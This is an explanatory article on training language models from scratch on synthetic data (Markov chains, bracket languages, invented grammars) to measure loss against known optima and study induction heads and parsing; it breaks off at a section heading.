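# Synthetic languages and controlled pretraining universes for studying language models

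## What a controlled pretraining universe is

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. The well-known ones learned mostly from text that people wrote, much of it web pages, and nobody can state the rules that produced those pages. A smaller group of researchers trains the same kind of model on data whose rules they wrote themselves, such as random walks between a few symbols, strings of brackets, sentences from an invented grammar, or biographies of people who never lived. These models are useless as assistants, but the researchers can work out the best possible prediction at any point in the data and so measure how much a model has learned. They can also change one property of the data and train again.

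### Next-token prediction and its loss

A tokenizer first cuts the training text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss on the next token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average of these losses over the data is the cross-entropy loss. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of 1/2 on the right token gives a loss of 1 bit, a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits, and a probability of 1 gives 0. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, in many small steps that lower the loss.

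Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier positions into the current one, with weights that depend on the content. A feed-forward step then processes each position separately. After the last layer, a linear step converts the final vector into next-token probabilities. Training from scratch means starting from random parameters, so the model starts with no knowledge from any earlier text.

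### What counts as a controlled universe

A controlled universe is a training set that comes entirely from rules the experimenter wrote and can vary. The generator is the program that samples training sequences from those rules. "Synthetic data" is a much looser term, and in industry it often means text that another language model wrote. *It's All Training* (2026), for instance, describes a pretraining corpus expanded from 58,000 Wikipedia articles in several languages. That method gives some control over the facts included and the mix of languages, but a language model chooses the wording, and nobody can write down the rules behind it.

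Researchers who alter natural text by a rule have a similar gap in their knowledge. Jumelet and Zuidema's *Transparency at the Source* mentions experiments that change the order of subject, object and verb in English sentences. The experimenters know exactly what they changed, but not the process that produced the English. They can therefore compare the altered text with the original, but cannot say how well an ideal model would do on either.

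A generated test is not a controlled universe either if the model being tested learned from the web. In the *Physics of Language Models* series of controlled experiments, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 thirty generated maths problems at each level of difficulty and found that a few worked examples were not enough for it to solve them. GPT-4 may have failed because its reasoning was weak, or because its training data contained few problems in that style.

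The case for training from scratch rests on this kind of ambiguity, which affects successes as much as failures. In another paper of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) consider the question "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?". A web-trained model that answers it may have extracted the fact from a biography, or its training data may have included the question itself. Deleting every copy of the question would not rule out the second possibility, because a French or garbled version could remain. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore invented 100,000 people, trained models from scratch on all their biographies, gave the models questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

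Some cases are borderline. Allen-Zhu and Li also had a language model, Llama, rewrite their biographies in a looser style, so they controlled the facts but not the wording. Jumelet and Zuidema used a learning procedure, rather than writing rules by hand, to extract a grammar of 2.5 million rules from 500,000 automatically parsed sentences. Judging by the output, those sentences probably came mostly from novels. Their setup still qualifies for most purposes, since every sentence the models saw came from explicit rules with known probabilities.

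### The main generators

The simplest generator is a Markov chain, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one (or, in a chain of order m, on the last m). A two-symbol chain that tends to repeat the current symbol gives strings like `0000000111111111100000`. The experimenter can use one chain for the whole training set. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a new chain for every sequence, so the model has to estimate the transition probabilities from that sequence.

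Bracket languages add long-distance dependencies. k-Dyck is the language of correctly nested brackets of k types, such as `([{}])`. k-Shuffle Dyck interleaves k bracket sequences, so every bracket still has to close, but pairs of different types may cross, as in `([{])}`. Both examples come from *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025), which used 64 types of bracket and generated strings by randomly opening or closing a bracket at each step.

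A probabilistic context-free grammar, or PCFG, is a set of rewriting rules with probabilities. Generation starts from a root symbol and keeps replacing hidden symbols until there are only terminal symbols, the ones that appear in the text. In the first paper of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) give a grammar in which the hidden symbol 11 can become 8 8, and each 8 can become 3 1 1 or 1 2. One expansion of 11 is therefore `31112`. Whole strings in this family of grammars can reach 729 digits, and they never include the tree of rules that generated them. The far larger grammar of Jumelet and Zuidema produces text closer to English, such as "Josh kept departing thirty hundred alibis no king."

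Other generators are designed to produce sentences. A templated biography inserts random facts into stock sentences, such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses such data because no fact in it follows from any other, which separates recall from reasoning. A maths generator, such as the one by Ye and colleagues, generates a random network of quantities, describes it in sentences like "The number of each Dance Studio's School Daypack equals 17," and adds a question and a worked solution.

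Researchers often place the more abstract generators on the Chomsky hierarchy, a nested ranking of formal languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise their strings. Regular languages, such as the strings of a Markov chain, need only a fixed, finite memory. Context-free languages, such as k-Dyck, need a stack, where the last item in is the first out, which makes it possible to match brackets to any depth. Context-sensitive languages also allow dependencies that cross, as in k-Shuffle Dyck with two or more types of bracket. Hu and colleagues point out that context-free grammars can model most of human syntax, with a few exceptions such as the crossing dependencies of Swiss German. The hierarchy is a poor predictor of how hard a language is for transformers to learn. They learn some context-free languages but fail on some regular ones, such as PARITY, which only requires tracking whether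 a count is odd or even. A grammar whose strings stop at 729 digits generates a finite set, so its language is formally regular, but a finite-state machine that recognised it would be impractically large.

### The loss floor, worked through

Take a chain with two states, 0 and 1, that stays put with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. No predictor can do better than to put 0.9 on a repeat. Nine times in ten its loss is then −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.152 bits, and one time in ten it is −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.322 bits. The average is

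0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.469 bits per token.

This is the chain's entropy rate, the randomness that the generator itself puts in, and no amount of training removes it. Anything above it is the model's own error. A model that ignores the current symbol and gives each symbol one half scores 1 bit. A model that puts 0.8 on a repeat scores 0.522, so its error is 0.053 bits; one that puts 0.99 on a repeat scores 0.677, and its overconfidence costs it four times as much. (On a short test sample the measured loss can land slightly below the floor by luck.)

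For a chain that switches from 0 to 1 with probability p and from 1 to 0 with probability q, the floor is (q·h(p) + p·h(q)) / (p + q), where h(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p). Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Markov*, proved that even a one-layer transformer can attain this floor with some setting of its parameters. For p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, the floor is 0.786 bits, and the test loss of their trained models converged to it.

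The Bayes-optimal predictor has the lowest expected loss possible, given the generator's rules and the tokens seen so far. If the chain changes with every sequence, even this predictor's loss starts above the entropy rate, because the predictor has to infer the chain first.

Raw losses are misleading unless they are compared with the floor, the lowest expected loss a model can achieve. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) uses pairs in which each A has exactly one B, while each B belongs to K equally likely As. The floor is zero for predicting B from A and log K for predicting A from B. When K is 8, log K is 3 bits, so a model with a loss of 0 bits in the first direction and 3 bits in the second has learned both perfectly.

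The lowest achievable loss can also be calculated for a grammar, though this takes more computing. Jumelet and Zuidema report theirs as perplexity, the exponential of the loss in nats, which one can think of as the number of equally likely options a model faces at each token. Their small GPT-2 reached 192.8 against an optimum of 183.1. The same architecture, trained on the original sentences from which they derived the grammar, scored 115.0, but the optimum for those sentences is unknown, so nobody can say which model came closer to its own optimum. The 183.1 is slightly uncertain because the algorithm was so slow that they computed it on only 1,100 tokens.

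### What control buys, and what each inference assumes

A model can reach an average loss near the floor without learning every rule. It can completely miss a hard rule that matters once in a thousand tokens, because those tokens barely affect the average. Using loss to show that a model has learned a particular rule requires measuring the gap between its loss and the floor where that rule applies.

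Control also lets researchers rule out contamination, meaning test material that leaked into training. Ye and colleagues reduce every solution to a template by blanking the numbers and renaming the variables. They compute a hash of each template (a number that a fixed function derives from it) and divide it by 23. Templates with remainders below 17 go to training and the others to testing, so no test problem shares a template with a training problem. The hardest training problems alone have at least 90 trillion possible templates, far too many for a model with roughly 100 million parameters to memorise. Treating a high score as evidence of a learned skill still assumes that problems with different templates are different enough, and such problems can share many steps. Ye and colleagues therefore also test out of distribution, on generator settings never used in training. They train on problems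 of at most 21 operations and test on problems of 28 or more.

The experimenter can also intervene on one property of the data and hold the rest fixed. Causal claims from a controlled universe assume that only that property changed, but control over the generator does not ensure this. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, describe a generator with two branches, one that emits strings of a's and one that emits PARITY strings. Increasing the share of PARITY strings also changes the average string length, so a better PARITY score could come from either change. They built a sampler that fixes the exact number of times a chosen part of the generator is used, whatever the generator's other settings, and compared the results with the usual method of sampling many generators and correlating counts with scores. The two methods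 disagreed in every setting they tried, and across a large set of random generators the correlational trend ran in the wrong direction.

Text generated from a grammar also comes with labels that show which hidden symbol stands above each token. Researchers can use such labels to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text. For natural text, someone has to annotate the property first and may make mistakes. Jumelet and Zuidema probed one of their models for parts of speech and reached about 90% accuracy. They used different words in the probe's training and test sets so that it could not just memorise each word's usual class.

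A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Jumelet and Zuidema found that the probe performed worse on tokens where the model's probabilities differed more from the grammar's, with a rank correlation of −0.51, and they conclude that representing parts of speech is a prerequisite for good prediction. The correlation alone does not establish this. Testing it would require removing the information and checking whether the predictions get worse.

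Failures also need careful interpretation. Makkuva and colleagues proved that their one-layer transformer can always represent the optimal solution, but for some chains training settled on a worse one. A failed run shows what one architecture learned under one training recipe. Concluding that the architecture can't learn the task assumes that no reasonable recipe would have done better.

### From small recurrent networks to the present

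The ideas behind controlled pretraining universes are old. Edelman and colleagues trace models that predict a word from the few words before it to Claude Shannon in 1948 and Chomsky in 1956. Around 1990, Jeffrey Elman and other cognitive scientists trained small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a running summary forward, on strings from artificial grammars. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that by 2020 researchers were training larger recurrent networks on music and formal grammars to see whether the structure carried over to human language, and that they soon did the same with transformers. It also lists newer sources of synthetic data, including logical derivations and the state histories of neural cellular automata (grids of cells that update one another by a learned rule).

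The most ambitious use so far is testing model designs. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, proposed five generated tasks, each meant to isolate one skill, and compared them to the frictionless planes of physics. He argued that in ordinary pretraining at university scale, the random starting point or the order of the data can move a benchmark score by 2 to 4 points, as much as many of the improvements under study. The comparison with physics rests on the assumption that whatever the generator leaves out would not change the result, which critics of synthetic data dispute. In a sequel, Allen-Zhu (2026) checked his predictions with 64 training runs on natural text, using models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and one to two trillion tokens, and reports that they largely held. The runs could not test every prediction, because almost every model stayed near chance on the simplest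 question that requires combining two stated facts. Training on natural text at that scale therefore could not rank the designs on this skill.

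## Markov chains and inference from context

A language model can learn a pattern from its context and use it to predict what comes next, without changing its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning, and Markov chains are a convenient way to study it. When the generator draws a new chain for every sequence, transition probabilities stored in the parameters don't help, so the model has to rely on the context.

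### Estimating a chain from one sequence

Edelman and colleagues draw each row of a chain's transition table from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities. When its parameter α is 1, every possible row is equally likely. When α is well below 1, most rows put nearly all their probability on a few states.

Suppose a chain with three states has produced `ABACABBA`. The current symbol is A, and the symbols that followed A earlier were B, C and B. The count-based estimator sets the probability of moving from state i to state j to c_ij / N_i, where N_i is the number of earlier moves from i and c_ij is the number of those that went to j. That gives 0 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C. Three observations are weak evidence for ruling out a move from A to A, and if A comes next, the loss is infinite.

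The Bayes-optimal estimator adds α to each count. With k states it is

(c_ij + α) / (N_i + kα).

With α = 1 this gives 1/6 for A, 1/2 for B and 1/3 for C, so an unexpected A costs log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. The two estimates converge as the sequence gets longer. (Strictly, the formula is optimal only if the generator picks the first symbol uniformly. Edelman and colleagues pick it according to the chain's long-run frequencies, so it carries a little information about the chain, but the effect soon becomes negligible.)

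A cruder strategy ignores order and predicts each symbol with a probability equal to its overall frequency in the sequence. Here the probabilities are 1/2 for A, 3/8 for B and 1/8 for C, so this strategy gives the highest probability to A, while both other estimators give A the lowest. Single-token frequencies are usually called unigram statistics, and frequencies of pairs are called bigram statistics.

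### The induction head

An induction head is an attention mechanism that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and predicts what followed them. The simplest version copies: if the text contains A B and now ends in A, it predicts B. The difficulty is that the vector at B's position starts out with only B and its place in the sequence, and no record that A came before it. Two attention layers solve this:

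1. In the first layer, each position attends to the position just before it and copies that token into its own vector. B's position now holds B together with its predecessor, A.
2. In the second layer, the final position, which holds A, attends to positions whose stored predecessor is A, and copies the token it finds there.

The statistical version differs only in that several positions match. In `ABACABBA`, the second, fourth and sixth positions have A as their stored predecessor, and they hold B, C and B. Attention weights sum to 1 and are split equally among the three, so each gets 1/3. The weighted average is 2/3 B and 1/3 C, which equals the count-based estimate.

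Edelman and colleagues gave parameters that let a two-layer transformer perform this calculation. A transformer's last step exponentiates and rescales its outputs, so the circuit should supply logarithms of probabilities rather than probabilities. They report, however, that a linear approximation gets close to the Bayes-optimal loss in practice.

### Phases of training

Edelman and colleagues tested whether training produces this circuit in two-layer transformers with attention but no feed-forward steps. The models were tiny, with vectors of 16 numbers, and most of the chains had two or three states and ran for 100 tokens. At intervals during training, they compared the models' predictions with those of each strategy using KL divergence, the extra loss from predicting with one distribution when another is correct.

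The models began with uniform predictions. The loss then fell quickly, and the predictions came close to the unigram strategy. After a long plateau, the loss dropped sharply again, nearly to the Bayes-optimal level, as the models reached the bigram strategy. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same phases at somewhat different times. By the end, the attention patterns matched the two steps of the induction head. In a one-layer transformer, the second drop never occurred.

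Models made the same stepwise progress on chains in which the next symbol depends on the previous two. Those with three attention heads per layer (separate attention computations that run in parallel) began by predicting every symbol with equal probability, then used the frequencies of single symbols, then of pairs, then of triples. Models with one head did no better than predictions based on pair frequencies.

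Edelman and colleagues changed the training data to test whether the unigram solution helps or hinders learning the bigram solution. If a two-state chain switches with the same probability from either state, both symbols are equally common in the long run, and unigram statistics predict the next symbol no better than guessing. Transformers trained on chains close to this kind learned the bigram solution much faster and without a long plateau, even when the test chains came from the original distribution. This suggests that the unigram solution delays the bigram one, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Neighbouring symbols in the new chains also depend on each other more strongly on average, so a model gains more by learning pairs, and this larger gain may itself speed up training.

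They explain the delay with a simplified model that has only two trainable parts: a list of weights that sets how far back the first layer attends, and a table that determines which tokens the second layer matches. The first training step correctly pushes the table towards matching identical tokens, but it pushes the weights mainly towards the current token, when the useful position is one back. An almost uniform table combined with attention to the current token is the unigram solution. Training starts to push the weights towards the previous token only after the table has improved. On the symmetric chains, the first step doesn't push the weights strongly towards the current token.

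There is some evidence that this account carries over to the transformers. The calculation predicts that the weights for looking back one, three and five tokens grow together, although only the first is useful. Edelman and colleagues found the same odd-numbered pattern in their transformers shortly before the second drop. However, when they trained the stripped-down model, it spent little or no time at the unigram solution, so it does not reproduce the plateau it is meant to explain.

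### Facts in the weights and facts in the context

When every sequence comes from a new chain, all the useful information about the transitions is in the context. Predicting ordinary text also takes general knowledge, such as which letters tend to follow "q". In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) built a generator whose text requires both to predict. Most of its transitions follow one fixed table of character pairs, estimated from a small sample of Shakespeare with 65 distinct characters, but a few trigger characters are exceptions. For each sequence, the generator picks a random output character for each trigger, and that character follows the trigger every time. For example, "a" might always be followed by "b" in one sequence and by "s" in the next.

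The first appearance of a trigger's output is unpredictable, so the test counts only the second appearance onward. A two-layer transformer predicted these outputs with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same characters throughout training, and 95% when they changed from sequence to sequence. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

With fixed triggers, the induction head was active only for those characters, so the weights stored the list of triggers. With changing triggers, the head was active for every repeated character, and the model had to resolve conflicts between the copied character and the fixed table. It often predicted the copied character when the table made that character unlikely.

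Bietti and colleagues then simplified the transformer to follow each weight matrix through training. They froze the token vectors at random values. Long random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a matrix built by summing products of paired vectors works as a lookup table. Multiplying it by one vector returns roughly that vector's partner. They could then check directly how many of the required pairs each matrix had stored.

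The model learned the fixed character pairs quickly and the induction head more slowly. It learned the induction head from the output backwards, starting with the matrix that turns an attended token into a prediction. Trigger matching in the second layer was easier to learn before the first layer's previous-token step than after it. When the researchers froze the output matrix, the attention matrices learned nothing. The output matrix could learn without the others because, when a trigger recurs, its output character is always somewhere in the context. Even a uniform average over the context therefore gives a faint signal for the right character.

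The induction head formed more slowly when the training data had fewer triggers, rare triggers, or triggers that changed between sequences. Models trained on output characters drawn from common Shakespearean pairs were less accurate on unusual outputs at test time, while models trained on uniformly random outputs did well on both common and unusual outputs.

### Proofs about training

A model that can represent a solution may still not learn it in training, as Makkuva and colleagues found with one-layer transformers. There are theorems about whether gradient descent, which lowers the loss step by step, finds the induction head, but they concern simplified models.

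Edelman and colleagues proved that two gradient steps are enough for their simplified model on two-state chains. Their proof requires particular learning rates and uses random chains for the first step and symmetric chains for the second. A symmetric chain switches from either state with the same probability, here close to one half. Bietti and colleagues proved that three steps can produce the copying circuit in a simplified set-up, but they trained one matrix per step, in the favourable order, and assumed unlimited data. Neither result covers a transformer whose parameters are all trained together on a fixed distribution.

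Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, proved a stronger result for a more general task, in which each position depends on an earlier position, called its parent, that need not be the one just before it. The parents stay the same in all sequences, but the transition probabilities change. For example, if every second token depends on the token to its left, the sequence is a list of questions and answers. The model has to learn each position's parent from the training data, and then estimate the transition probabilities from each sequence.

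Nichani and colleagues proved that, when each position has at most one parent, gradient descent on a simplified two-layer transformer stores the arrangement of dependencies in the first attention layer and drives the avoidable loss towards zero. The first layer's gradient measures how much information each pair of positions shares. Information can only be lost as it passes along a chain of dependencies, so a position shares the most with its parent, and that entry of the attention matrix grows fastest. In the special case of an ordinary Markov chain, the transformer learns an induction head. The theorem assumes sequences much longer than the number of symbols. For positions with several parents, they constructed a solution with more heads and found in experiments that trained transformers arrived at it, but they have no proof about training.

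### Choosing between structures

In all these tasks, the pattern of dependence between tokens is the same for every sequence. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) instead keeps the transition probabilities fixed and varies the lag. In one sequence each token depends on the previous token, and in another on the token two or three places back. A model can store the transition probabilities, but it has to infer the lag from each sequence.

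The Bayes-optimal predictor makes a prediction for each lag and weights it by the lag's probability given the tokens so far. The three-layer construction in the paper approximates this. The first layer scores how well each lag explains each token, the second collects these scores over the whole sequence, and the third attends to the token at the lag with the best average score. Trained three-layer transformers performed as well as the construction and had similar attention patterns, while two-layer attention-only models could not solve the task.

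The scores are not true likelihoods, so the method works only if the correct lag has the highest average score. The paper proves that it does in simpler cases, such as two possible lags, and checks the rest numerically.

### Which estimator attention computes

The count-based estimator becomes less reliable on higher-order chains because each context appears less often. With five symbols and dependence on the last two, there are 25 possible contexts, and each appears only two or three times on average in a sequence of 64 tokens. Statisticians who built n-gram models, which predict from counts of short token sequences, smoothed these sparse counts by either adding a constant to every count or mixing in estimates from shorter contexts. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) showed in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* that an induction head can do both kinds of smoothing.

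Soft attention blends the bigram and unigram estimates. In `ABACABBA`, the matching positions hold B, C and B, and the non-matching ones hold A, A, B and A. Suppose attention gives a matching position nine times the weight of a non-matching one. The total weight is 3 × 9 + 4 = 31, of which B gets 19, C gets 9 and A gets 3, so the prediction is about 0.61 for B, 0.29 for C and 0.10 for A. With longer contexts, such as two tokens, a position that matches only one of the two gets an intermediate weight.

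Adding a constant requires a start token, a marker placed before every sequence. If attention gives no weight to non-matching positions and gives the start token three times the weight of one match, half the attention in the example goes to the start token, which contributes 1/6 to each of the three symbols. The three matches contribute 2/6 to B and 1/6 to C. The sums are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, which is the Bayes-optimal estimate for α = 1.

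Trained transformers used whichever method suited the task. When the rows of the transition table were independent, models without a start token relied on soft matching, while models with a start token added constants and came close to the Bayes-optimal predictor. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues also sampled tables in which contexts that end in the same symbol have similar rows. On these tables, models used soft matching even with a start token, and they beat every fixed constant the researchers tried. A construction with two adjustable numbers performed as well as the fully trained models, including standard transformers with feed-forward layers. The optimal attention weights are still unknown.

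### Few chains and shifted priors

Most of these experiments give the model an endless supply of new chains. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, instead trained models on between 1 and 10,000 chains, each with 30 states and mostly sparse rows (α = 0.1). When trained on many chains, models whose vectors had 32 numbers or fewer could neither memorise the transition tables nor learn to estimate them from context. Larger models trained on few chains memorised the tables and failed on new chains. When trained on many chains, they switched abruptly from memorising to estimating, and the induction-head pattern appeared in their attention.

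Lepage and colleagues also trained models on a single chain but shuffled the names of its states for every sequence. These models did about as well on new chains as models that saw a fresh chain each time, so the number of chains is not what matters in itself. Shuffling makes a stored table useless because the names of the 30 states can be shuffled in 30! ways.

A model that estimates from context can still carry assumptions from its training data. Lepage and colleagues tested models trained at α = 0.1 on chains with larger α, whose rows are less sparse, and the error rose considerably. An ideal learner would show some of this increase too. In a sequence of 1,000 tokens, each state appears about 33 times on average. The Bayes-optimal predictor for α = 0.1 gives an unseen successor a probability of about 0.1/36, or 0.3%, whereas the correct probability for chains with α = 1 is about 1/63,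 or 1.6%. The rise in error is therefore consistent with the model having learned a proper estimator for the wrong prior.

The standard models also did worse on chains with fewer than 30 states, and could not handle more than 30 because they had no vectors for the extra states. Lepage and colleagues got around this by giving the states new random vectors in every sequence. With a larger network, this version handled chains with more than twice as many states as in training, and its error rose less as α grew, though it was slightly worse on chains like those it had trained on.

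### A model trained only on invented languages

A Dirichlet prior over small chains covers a very narrow set of possible languages. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) applied the same method to a much broader prior and tested the result on real text. The model has about 300 million parameters and reads bytes, the 256 values that computers use to store text. It was trained on 150 billion bytes of synthetic data, with a new random "language" for every sequence and no natural text.

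Each language is a small random network of 8 to 32 nodes. Every node holds a number between −1 and 1 and updates it from the values of a few other nodes, using a randomly chosen formula and a little noise. Most nodes update at every step, but some update only once every 2, 4, 8 or more steps, up to 64, which creates dependencies over longer distances. At each step, the generator reads eight of the nodes, turns each into a 0 or a 1, and outputs the resulting byte. The other nodes stay hidden, so the last byte alone is not enough to predict the next one. With suitable settings, the output resembles natural text in several statistics, including byte frequencies and how slowly the dependence between bytes fades with distance.

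Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich then gave the model Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, with its parameters frozen. A uniform guess has a loss of 8 bits per byte. The model's loss fell steadily as it processed more text, reaching between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte after a million bytes, depending on the language. These figures do not measure the languages' relative difficulty, because an English character usually takes one byte and a Chinese character three.

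The model also predicted data better than the other methods compared in all six non-text domains. On source code it needed 1.54 bits per byte, against 1.82 for PPMd, the best of three general-purpose compression methods. Its lead on DNA was tiny, at 1.94 bits against 1.99 for simple pair statistics, and a plain code for four bases needs only 2. Given a long list of consecutive numbers, it learned to write the next one, including carries. It also saw 8,192 examples showing which of two three-digit numbers is larger. It was then right 97% of the time when one number was half the other, and 68% when they were close together.

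The model's score on prime numbers, one of the more striking results, is consistent with it having found the simplest periodic patterns and does not require anything like a test for primes. On a sequence that marks which whole numbers are prime, the model's loss settled at 0.28 bits per symbol, compared with 0.37 for a predictor that uses only the density of primes around a million. That predictor's loss falls to about 0.30 if it also uses the fact that even numbers above 2 are never prime, and to about 0.25 if it uses divisibility by 3 as well. On the binary digits of π, the model's loss stayed at 1 bit, no better than chance.

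Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich acknowledge that after a million bytes, or roughly 200,000 English words, the model still predicts Wikipedia less well than modern language models trained on trillions of tokens. The argument that training approximates the Bayes-optimal predictor applies only to sequences from their generator, so the success on real text is an empirical finding. The tests on text measured only the loss, which does not show how much grammar or meaning the model inferred. Natural text also influenced training indirectly, because the researchers chose the generator's training settings according to how well the models transferred to natural language.

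## Bracket languages, grammars and nested structure

In nested structure, the distance between dependent tokens varies, unlike in the Markov chains of the previous section, where a token depends on others a fixed distance back. In "The keys to the old cabinet are missing", the verb agrees with "keys" and not with the nearer "cabinet", and it would still agree with "keys" if the phrase in between were longer. Bracket languages and grammars let researchers study this kind of dependency in isolation. As with Markov chains, a transformer may be able to represent a solution that training does not find. Even a model that does well on strings like its training data may fail on longer or more deeply nested ones.

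### Counting depth

Counting is enough to check a string of 1-Dyck, which has a single type of bracket. The depth at a position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets. A string is correctly nested if its depth ends at 0 and never drops below 0. For `(()())` the depths are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, so the string is valid. For `())(` they are 1, 0, −1, 0, so the string is invalid because its second closing bracket has nothing to close. Attention is well suited to this counting because a head that spreads its weight evenly over all positions so far computes the number of opening brackets divided by the number of positions.

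With two types of bracket, counting is no longer enough to check nesting. In `([)]`, the round and square brackets each balance and neither count ever goes negative, but the pairs cross. The string therefore belongs to 2-Shuffle Dyck, which can be checked with one count per type, but not to 2-Dyck.

To reject a string like `([)]`, a checker has to work out which opening bracket each closing bracket matches. It can do this using depth, which is the number of brackets open just after an opening bracket or just before a closing one. In a correctly nested string, opening and closing brackets alternate at each depth, and each closing bracket matches the previous bracket at its depth. In `([)]` the depths are 1, 2, 2, 1, so the `)` is paired with the `[`, and their types differ. Hu and colleagues write this check as a program that numbers the positions at each depth and uses depth and number together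 to find the pairs. To number a position, the program must compare its depth with the depths at all earlier positions.

### Upper and lower bounds on what transformers can express

Two logics make the difference between these checks precise. Programs in both count the positions in a string that meet some condition, and can check, for example, that exactly three positions hold an *a*. First-order logic with majority, FO(M), is an upper bound on what transformers can do, because for every transformer there is an FO(M) program that accepts exactly the same strings. C-RASP, a restricted version of FO(M), is a lower bound, because for every C-RASP program there is a transformer that accepts exactly the same strings.

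The most important restriction is that a condition in C-RASP may refer to only one position at a time. Depth counting respects this. Numbering the positions at each depth does not, because it compares two positions. Hu and colleagues use this to place four languages, which they chose as candidates for a warm-up before natural text:

| Language | Example | Chomsky hierarchy | Definable in |
|---|---|---|---|
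| 1-Dyck | `((()))` | context-free | C-RASP |
| k-Dyck, k ≥ 2 | `([{}])` | context-free | FO(M), not C-RASP |
| k-Shuffle Dyck, k ≥ 2 | `([{])}` | context-sensitive | C-RASP |
| Copy language | `123123` | context-sensitive | FO(M), not C-RASP |

Each string in the copy language is a sequence followed by an exact copy of itself, so checking it also requires comparing pairs of positions. k-Shuffle Dyck ranks above k-Dyck on the Chomsky hierarchy but has a simpler program, because its bracket pairs may cross and the checker never has to match them. k-Dyck and the copy language lie between the two bounds, so the logics alone do not determine whether a transformer can recognise them.

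A recogniser accepts or rejects a whole string, while a language model predicts each next token. Good prediction in k-Dyck depends on the type of the most recent unclosed bracket, whereas in k-Shuffle Dyck it depends only on which bracket types are still open.

### Training on a grammar that is hard to parse

Brackets mark where each phrase begins and ends, but most grammars have no such markers, and the same tokens can fit several structures. Allen-Zhu and Li designed their grammars to make the structure as hard as possible to work out. The grammars have seven levels: a root, five levels of hidden symbols, and digits at the bottom. In the hardest ones, every level below the root has only three symbols, so a short run of digits reveals little about the tree above it. In one grammar, for instance, the hidden symbol 8 can become 1 2, and the hidden symbol 9 can become 1 2 1. The digits `121`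 may therefore be a complete 9, or an 8 followed by the first digit of the next phrase.

The hardest invented grammar probably generates more than 10⁸⁰ strings, but a random string of 300 digits will almost certainly break its rules. Transformers much smaller than GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, can't learn this grammar. An English grammar derived from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed sentences, is much easier. Its sentences average 28 tokens, and transformers with about 100,000 parameters learn it to good accuracy.

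Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2 small and several variants on strings from each grammar. They had the models generate strings without a prompt or complete a new string from its first 50 digits. Most of the generated strings obeyed the grammar, and their estimated entropy was close to the grammar's, so the models had not just memorised a few strings.

The original GPT-2, which has a separate learned vector for each position in the text, did worst on the hard grammars. Variants that encode the distance between two tokens did better. On the hardest grammar, the average KL divergence from the correct next-digit probabilities was 0.0046 for the original and 0.0004 for one of these variants.

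### Whether the model parses

The standard way to parse such a string is dynamic programming, which solves short stretches first and reuses the answers for longer ones. For each stretch and each hidden symbol, the algorithm records whether the symbol could have produced the stretch. In the earlier example of `31112`, it first finds that `311` and `12` can each come from an 8, and then that 8 8 can come from an 11. It continues until it reaches the root.

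Allen-Zhu and Li looked in their trained models for both parts of this procedure, the stored answers and the step that combines them. To find the stored answers, they trained linear probes to predict the hidden symbol above each digit at every level. On the hardest grammar, the probes were 93% to 100% accurate for the model with relative positions, compared with 45% to 71% for an untrained transformer. On one of the easier grammars, however, the untrained transformer scored 93% for the symbols just below the root, so a high score there is weak evidence of learning.

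These probes could draw on the whole string, but at the last digit of a phrase, the activations at that digit and its immediate neighbours were enough to identify the phrase's hidden symbol. DeBERTa, a model that learns by filling in masked tokens, did not store the symbols near the root in this way.

To find the combining step, they examined attention. Most of it depended on the distance between two tokens. After they subtracted the average for each distance, a second pattern remained, in which tokens at the ends of phrases attended to the nearest earlier phrase ends. A parser would have to do something similar, because if the answer for the first of two neighbouring stretches is stored at its last digit, the model has to read that position to join the two.

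The probes show that the parse is recoverable from the activations. It is less certain that the models compute it by dynamic programming, and a control model in the same paper weakens the evidence from attention. This model's attention is fixed. Each head takes a plain average over a window of past tokens, so it cannot single out the ends of phrases. Probes on this model were just as accurate, at 93% to 100% on the hardest grammar. Its KL divergence was 0.0011, which is lower than the original GPT-2's but higher than the relative-position variant's. Models therefore don't need attention between phrase ends to represent the phrases, although such attention may explain why the best models predicted even better.

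Allen-Zhu and Li claim only that the models do something like dynamic programming, since the algorithm has exponentially many possible implementations. A more direct test would be to block attention between the ends of phrases and check whether the model then makes the same mistakes as a parser missing those intermediate results.

### Learning in parallel or in stages

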